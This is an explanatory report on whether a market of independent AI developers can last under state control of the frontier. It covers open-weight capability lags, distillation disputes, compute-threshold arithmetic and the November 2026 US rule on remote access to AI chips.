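# Whether many independent AI developers can persist when a state controls the frontier

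## What control of frontier AI means, and what coexistence would mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models, and until 2026 they largely decided for themselves who could use them. Governments have begun to take part in that decision, and some writers expect or want a state to end up directing a single developer. The question is whether a market of independently controlled advanced AI systems can last once a state controls the frontier.

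One case from 2026 shows the difficulty. In June the US government pulled Claude Fable 5, a new model from the US developer Anthropic, three days after its launch (Pritchard, *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch*, 2026). On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone may download, which matched a score that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison using an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models across years. The restriction on Fable 5 had ended by August, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a list price for it in that month. If the restriction had lasted until December, the US government would have been withholding a general level of ability that anyone could download from Amazon for free.

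"General level" matters in that sentence because equal scores on a broad index can hide large differences in individual skills. The figures Amazon (2026) published with Ergo put the model slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test (74.2 to 71.2), but far behind on a test of scientific work at the command line (21.3 to 67.9). A government worried about one dangerous skill would want to know when rivals match that skill, which it can't learn from a broad index.

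Sometimes rivals match a frontier advance almost immediately. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the US government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, among other bodies. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In a joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. An order to only one of these two companies would therefore have left the other with much the same discovery.

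### The four layers between a chip and a user

An AI system reaches its user through four layers: chips and data centres, training, weights, and hosted access. Different people make the decisions at each layer, so "control of AI" can mean different things depending on which layers a state controls.

The lowest layer of control is over chips. Training and running a model both take compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and frontier developers do this work on specialised chips in large data centres. Chip designers, chip factories and data-centre operators choose their customers within limits the US government sets through export licences. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the newest rule, from November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide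 more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is a regulatory measure of chip speed that officials add up across linked sites. The rule therefore covers companies that rent chips abroad as well as companies that buy them.

Training comes next and has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to reduce its errors. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes the base model more useful through fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. The developer decides what to train and when. The US government's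 role at this layer appears informal so far, and its request to pause the encryption work is the clearest example.

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model and alter it. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each fragment of text it processes, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). At one byte each, the weights take up about 1.1 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive, though running the model costs more than storing it.

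A developer can keep a model's weights secret or publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Publication is hard to undo because every downloaded copy works without the developer's help. In the United States, the choice is mainly the developer's for now. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the November rule also removed an export control on the weights of very advanced models. The previous administration wrote that control in January 2025, and the present one had said it would not enforce it.

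Publishing weights also gives away less than the word "open" suggests. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People who download such a model can change it but cannot repeat its pre-training.

Most people have only hosted access to a model, which means the developer keeps the weights on servers that receive users' requests and return answers. The host can see each request, refuse some of them and close an account. It can also offer different versions of the same model to different customers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model at one price. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to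 certain enterprise customers.

Until the summer of 2026, developers themselves drew up the lists of customers who could use their newest models. Two unnamed people told CNBC that the White House now dictates which companies and other bodies may use these models, according to a report that ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true if officials make requests that a company finds hard to refuse.

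### Ownership, control and the number of developers

In this report, control means the power to decide what to train, whom to serve and whether to publish weights. It differs from ownership, which means holding the shares and taking the profit. A company that makes these three decisions itself is an independent developer, whoever its shareholders are.

Owning a developer is different from controlling it. The US government did not need shares in Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A state could also buy a tenth of a developer and have no say over its next release. Soft nationalisation usually means state control through contracts, licences, security rules or equity that stops short of full ownership, and parts of the American arrangement already resemble it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled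 back several" of them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system de facto licensing. When he wrote in mid-October, the administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

A market can have many sellers but few independent developers. Customers can get Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, but a decision by Anthropic, or by a government with power over it, could remove the model from all four. A market in which ten firms resell one model is not decentralised, however hard they compete on price and service. Conversely, a single seller can offer models from several independent developers. Bedrock also carries models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three Chinese developers that train their models separately from Anthropic and from one another.

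Some firms fall between those that pre-train their own models and those that resell access to someone else's. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* lists a report that Cognition, which makes coding software, built its SWE-2.1 model by reinforcement learning on top of an open-weight base from Moonshot. Cognition is in a stronger position than a reseller because nobody can switch off a copy it already holds, but it has no assurance of a better base next year. If Moonshot stopped publishing, Cognition would have to find another supplier or begin pre-training itself.

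The narrowest definition of centralisation also depends on pre-training. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) into one project. By "centralised" they mean that only one project does pre-training. Their note describes a version in which that project does only the pre-training and safety testing and must share nearly-best models with many private companies, which fine-tune them and sell access. This arrangement would still be centralised, even though customers would see many brands. Hadshar and Davidson also recognise that it might not last, because market mechanisms inside a single project are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so whoever set them up could remove them.

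Licensing does not meet this definition. The same note describes several projects that each need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model, and classifies this as a way of governing multiple projects. This is reasonable because a company refused approval keeps its staff, chips and earlier models, can apply again, and can still judge and criticise what its rivals build. Nobody is in that position in a single-project world. Hadshar and Davidson similarly point out that a government can be deeply involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships without reducing the number of projects to one.

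The narrow definition of centralisation misses some cases. A licensing body that approved only one applicant, year after year, would create a single pre-training project without anyone having voted for one. A government could also let five companies keep pre-training but choose all their customers. A wider definition is therefore also useful, in which centralisation is the movement of decisions about training, customers and publication from several developers to a state or one body. The extreme case is a single national developer, a project that a state owns or directs and that alone may train frontier models in its territory. The United States in December 2026 is not centralised under the narrow definition, but it has been centralising under the wider one since June.

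### Who trains frontier models in December 2026

The leading models are American and closed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November, and customers can use them only through hosted access, according to TecAdmin. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists 44 major proprietary models released in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Elon Musk's xAI also trains large models, but TecAdmin's November table includes none of them.

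Developers that publish weights are behind the leaders. On 3 December, by Raschka's figures, Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. Mozilla had found the same order in a different index on 1 September, when the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Whether the open-weight developers count as frontier developers depends on how broadly one reads "at or near". The table includes them because they pre-train their own models and would be the most likely to move up if the leaders stopped.

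| Developer | Country | Recent model | Weights of that model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Closed | TecAdmin |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | Closed | TecAdmin |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) | Closed | TecAdmin |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | Published | Amazon |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo (1 December) | Published | Amazon |
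| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November) | Published | Raschka |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (16 November) | Closed | TecAdmin |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Published | Amazon |

A developer's country is not a reliable guide to whether it publishes its models' weights. Alibaba, a Chinese company, kept Qwen4-Max closed but has published the weights of other models, and Meta, an American one, also has both closed and open-weight models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai publish weights too. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, dates Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to 4 September.

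There are fewer strong developers outside the two big countries. MBZUAI, a research university in Abu Dhabi, published K2 Horizon in September. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports a score of 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index. The Interconnects listing, the only one that has both models, puts K2 Horizon at 37.8, well behind the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at 48.6. The two K2 Horizon scores may come from different versions of the index. A Swiss public consortium has been more open than any of these companies. Mozilla reports that the consortium released weights, data and training code together, but presents the result as a national model and does not claim that it competes at the top.

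### Three kinds of coexistence

"Coexistence" could describe several different situations, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another. Three are worth testing separately. More than one can exist at once, since one state may supervise its developers while another leaves its own alone.

One form of coexistence is a free market below a state-controlled frontier. The state decides who may use the most capable models, and everyone else may train, sell and publish anything weaker. This requires a capability limit that rises over time. Suppose the US government had set the limit in June at the level of Fable 5. Amazon would have reached it in December, and officials would then have had to raise it or stop Amazon from publishing. If they raise it each time, the market survives and the state holds only a head start. If they never do, every developer that keeps improving eventually reaches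 the limit, and the free part of the market stops growing. This arrangement therefore depends most on how long the head start lasts.

Another form of coexistence is several independent developers working at the frontier under state supervision. The state may inspect models, delay them or limit their customers, but more than one company continues to pre-train frontier models and makes most of its own decisions. The handling of the encryption findings comes close to this. Two rivals made the discovery separately, reported it, and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. The arrangement fails if the state takes over so many decisions that the companies become its contractors, separate only in name. It would also fail if the cost of supervision drove out all but one of them. Outsiders would struggle to tell when either failure had happened, especially while the rules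 stay secret.

The last is a market that survives only outside the controlling state's territory. If the United States moved to a single national developer, Moonshot, Mistral and MBZUAI would not have to close, and people elsewhere could still choose among their models. Americans might still download the weights, lawfully or otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and anyone designing a purely national control would have to account for the others. But a market abroad still depends on its supply of chips. The November rule already applies to data centres in any country when the customer is Chinese, so a state that controls the chip supply may be able to restrict developers it has no authority over.

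## How soon other developers reach a frontier capability

A government that restricts a frontier model gains the time it takes another developer to offer much the same capability. This lag runs from when a capability first appears at the frontier to when it appears in another group of models. Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, though the figure depends on which skill is tested and who tests it.

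### What spreads a capability and what concentrates it

Rivals learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight reasoning model, although *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 did not catch up completely. Developers of open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. Published papers also help rivals, and researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers usually omit, such as which experiments failed. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and increasingly stay there to work.

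Open weights let another developer skip the most expensive stage of training. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said that its GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai had already published the GLM-5.2 weights under a permissive licence, so any company with the skill and the chips could have tried to make a similar improvement.

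Frontier capability also gets cheaper as chips improve and developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each roughly a tenth of the size of the earlier GPT-4. Smaller models cost less to run, so more people can use a capability once somebody publishes a model that has it.

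The need for money and chips, by contrast, slows other developers down. Cottier, who has studied how language models spread, argues that a developer can significantly limit a model's spread if training it takes a lot of expensive computing and the developer keeps the weights. Otherwise the developer has to rely more on keeping its methods secret. Training has become expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Publications* list. Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The gap is very large, even though Z.ai can also spend money raised from investors.

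Revenue and data can reinforce that difference. A developer with a popular model earns money to buy more chips, and may be able to learn from the examples of real work its users produce. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Publishing weights is part of the reason, because other firms can then sell access to the same model.

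### Distillation and the disputes over it

Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of a more capable one. The developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and uses them as training examples, which spares the developer from producing those solutions another way. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The disputes of 2026 are about companies distilling a competitor's hosted model without permission.

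Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September it had caught and blocked unauthorised distillation. Anthropic named Zhipu and Moonshot among the Chinese developers responsible. Lin also writes that OpenAI reported stopping an attempt to extract reasoning that its models hide from users, and tied some of that activity to people connected with Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

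Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. Several other leading Chinese developers also dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

These positions could both be partly right, since a company could use a rival's outputs and also improve its architecture. The accusations don't establish how much of any model's ability came from each. The Decoder treats Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattack tests as support for the accusation against Moonshot. Those results are weak evidence, because a developer with fewer chips and no access to a rival's outputs might also do badly on the tests.

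Distillation probably helps most with updates between major releases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts to stop it would affect Chinese developers' post-training first, while large pre-training runs depend more on access to computing power. So a successful crackdown might slow the next few updates without preventing a well-funded developer from training a new base model.

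American developers are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning gives imitators less to copy. The large developers have also asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against distillation and theft. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting the safe harbour only to companies that agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule. Capabilities could then still spread through the published models while the companies restricted distillation.

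### What the measured lags show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looked for the last date on which the best model then available was not significantly better than it.

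Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). Judged by these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had reached the frontier of five months earlier.

The average lag over the whole period was six months on this strict test. Epoch's headline figure is four months because Epoch also counts near matches. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

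Epoch's figure may be too low for two reasons. Its index leaves out private benchmarks, on which open-weight models tend to do worse, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, so it misses models that the leading companies do not release.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag for one dangerous skill. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. It also ran models ten times each through simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude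 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag on its tests had shrunk.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. More importantly, GLM-5.2 had only reached the level of models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The four-to-seven-month figure therefore can't be used to estimate how long open developers will take to repeat those jumps.

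A newer estimate of the lag is slightly longer. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months before, as measured by Epoch's cyber index. Z.ai's own results had suggested a smaller gap. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities. A developer that picks one public test can appear level with the frontier even when a broader measure shows it half a year behind.

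The measured gap between models can depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. *How far behind are open models* also finds, across a wider set of tests, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the companies that host open models for private testing run them badly.

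General indices also give conflicting results. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives further results from Raschka's comparison, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model, 71 days behind, but the comparison with GPT-4 mentioned above found a delay of more than a year for a Llama model of the same size. The two comparisons used different tests and may have compared Llama with different closed models.

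| Who measured it | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
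| Raschka, via Head Topics | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Some observers thought the lag had nearly vanished in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by the British and American institutes, found the model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, an area that governments worry about.

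All these measurements compare public releases, but companies have a capability before their customers can use it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies often take months to release a finished model, while Chinese companies spend those months improving theirs. If so, the real technical lag is longer than the measured one. A government that delays American releases for safety testing also shortens the public lag, because rivals keep working during the delay.

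### A simple model of catching up

The lag can also be estimated from costs. Suppose the first developer spends C dollars on the training run that reaches a new capability, and the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C/gᵗ. An outsider with a budget of B can afford it when that cost has fallen to B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For illustration, let the first run cost $1 billion and the outsider have $50 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 20. That takes about 2.7 years if g is 3, 1.7 years if g is 6, and 1.1 years if g is 16. These costs are made up to show how the formula behaves and don't describe any actual model.

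The answer depends heavily on g, which has no agreed value, partly because it can be defined in different ways. A narrow definition counts only better training methods. A broader one also includes cheaper chips, better data and whatever an outsider learns from existing models, so it should give a higher value. Someone who thinks that many efficiency gains stop working at larger scales would choose a lower value, and at g = 1.5 the same outsider would wait 7.4 years.

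Epoch's table of models allows a rough check. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and Epoch estimates that its training used about 6.4 times less computing. This implies that the computing needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, close to the lowest value in the example. Another pair of models implies a much faster fall. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 slightly outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about eight times less computing. If that were the true rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of several thousand in a year.

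Anthropic's training run was probably never the cheapest way to reach that score. Anthropic may have used some of its computing power on abilities that the index doesn't measure, and DeepSeek could learn from a year of other companies' work. The formula overestimates the wait whenever the first developer pays more than the lowest possible price at the time.

Observed lags are also shorter than the formula suggests for other reasons. Moonshot and DeepSeek begin training without waiting for an American release, so they do much of their catching up before the release from which the lag is measured. Their budgets also grow. If an outsider doubles its budget every year, t falls as much as it would if g doubled, from 2.7 years to 1.7 in the example.

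The formula gives a much longer lag than the one observed between American and Chinese models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. With C/B at 16 and g at 3, the formula gives two and a half years. The comparison is crude because a country's total computing power isn't the budget for one training run, but it suggests that the formula suits a newcomer, such as a university starting from scratch, better than an established rival.

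### Could the lag grow until only one developer is left?

The same formula can also support the view that the frontier will narrow. The lag stays constant only if outsiders' budgets grow as fast as the leaders'. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If a leader's training budget quadruples each year and an outsider's only doubles, then at g = 3 each new frontier model takes the outsider about 4.6 months longer to match than the previous year's did. After a few years the outsider would be matching models that most customers had stopped using.

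Some recent evidence fits this prediction. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, but this projection assumes that the measures against distillation will work. Chan also expects the performance gap to widen in the near term. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing. Tom's Hardware also cites scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's main index, but that index had just changed its tests, so the gap can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

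The measurements so far don't show a clear trend. Epoch's general estimate rose from 3 months to 4. AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and Epoch's later cyber estimate is near the top of the newer range. More companies were getting close to the open-weight frontier. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI noted that an increasing number of Chinese companies had reached the domestic frontier.

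The gap in ability between the frontier and other developers can grow even if their lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so four months of progress now brings a larger gain. A government worried about what an enemy can do with an older model may care more about this larger gap than about when the enemy catches up.

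AI systems that speed up AI research could have the same effect. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of its developer's research, and a rival builds an equally useful model six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old speed. Once the rival has its own model, it also works twice as fast. It remains six months behind, but the difference in ability has doubled. The lag itself would grow if the rival got less help from the same capability, which could easily happen because running many AI researchers takes many chips. The leader might also keep its best research model private, so others couldn't learn from it.

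The case that AI self-improvement is already pushing rivals out of the market is weak. In November Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Interconnects suggests that self-improvement could instead favour Chinese developers, if it depends on user data and they continue to release models sooner. But a speed-up inside one company might not appear in public comparisons until months after it begins.

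The lead at the frontier has changed hands often, including four times in under four months in Epoch's table. OpenAI had the top score there after August 2025. Google took it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, OpenAI recovered it with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, Google took it again with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI regained it with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Three of these changes involved differences of about a point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores, so it may be more accurate to call the two companies level. Anthropic has since joined them. Its Fable 5 was the top closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index on 17 June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and Fable 5.2 led that index in late November.

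None of these companies has pulled away from the others, as one should have by now if scale alone decided who leads. The cost of training has so far kept the leading group small, and no open-weight developer has taken the overall lead. Google's two leads over OpenAI lasted 23 and 14 days, so a government that controlled only one of the two companies might have gained a few weeks. It would have to control every leading company to gain the four to eight months that separate open-weight models from the frontier.

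## Control through chips and data centres

Control of the chip supply gives a state some power over every leading developer, including those abroad. Chips are also easier to keep track of than weights. Someone who gets into a developer's servers can copy a model's weights, and the developer may never notice because it still has the original. A chip can only be in one place, and making another takes one of the most advanced factories in the world.

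Very few companies can manufacture the chips that frontier developers train on. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The US government can therefore apply controls before a chip reaches any customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the chip's designer has official approval or the factory can show that the chip is not restricted. Showing this became harder in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

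Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A government can also check a company's account of its chips against the amount of power the company uses. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

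### How many chips a training run takes

The number of chips a training run needs is its total compute divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips = total FLOP / (FLOP per second × share of that speed in use × seconds)

Training uses only part of a chip's speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent use, a chip that can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 145,000 of these chips, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290.

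The table adds a rough power figure, which assumes 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of cooling and networking.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

The largest of these runs needs the output of a small power station, so officials could find it from electricity records alone. They would probably miss the smallest, which uses about as much electricity as a big office building.

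An inspector can also use the formula in reverse. The number of chips at a site and the number of days they ran give an upper limit on the training that could have happened there. These numbers don't show how much of that time was spent on training, since the same chips can also be used to answer customers' requests.

### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

A government that wants to supervise only large training runs has to set a size threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but what a model trained with that much compute can do changes over time.

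If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take a twenty-seventh of that in three years, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The threshold would have to fall to the same figure to keep covering that capability. A developer could then reach the capability with about 1,070 chips instead of 29,000.

The compute needed will fall at an uncertain rate, so nobody can write a reliable schedule of threshold reductions into law in advance. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.5 a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ after three years. If it fell sixfold each year, the threshold would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²³, which takes about 130 chips.

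Whether a fixed threshold works depends on its purpose. If a government wants to examine each new capability when it first appears, it can leave the threshold at 10²⁶, because the leading developers' training runs keep growing and will stay above it. To keep a particular capability, such as skill at finding software vulnerabilities, out of most people's hands, it has to keep lowering the threshold and would supervise more developers every year, including many far from the frontier.

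### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The most important US chip control of 2026 closes a gap in earlier rules. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in 2023 it stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through affiliates abroad. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that many of these companies then rented computing power from overseas data centres. This made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

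The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its response on 15 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Unusually, the announcement names the Treasury and the National Security Council as having written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

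The rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance for computing provided to companies from Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit values counts as 16,000 units, so 750 of them reach the threshold. TechCrunch also gave a figure of 750 for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA.

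At 40 per cent use, 750 such chips can do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The largest run in the table used roughly 190 times as much, so the chips a Chinese company may rent without triggering the rule are far too few for a frontier run. The threshold is also stricter than the one in a January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced. That rule exempted orders of up to 26.9 million units, or roughly 1,700 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

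Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 Nvidia chips and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. If the supplier learns about the Chinese customer, it needs a licence to ship the chips. It would also need a licence if the customer were a Japanese company training a model for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight explain.

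If the data centre rents the chips to Japanese customers at first and switches to a Chinese developer later, it also needs permission for the change of use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this requirement can apply to chips already installed. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

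The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the end customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users higher than normal in these countries. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

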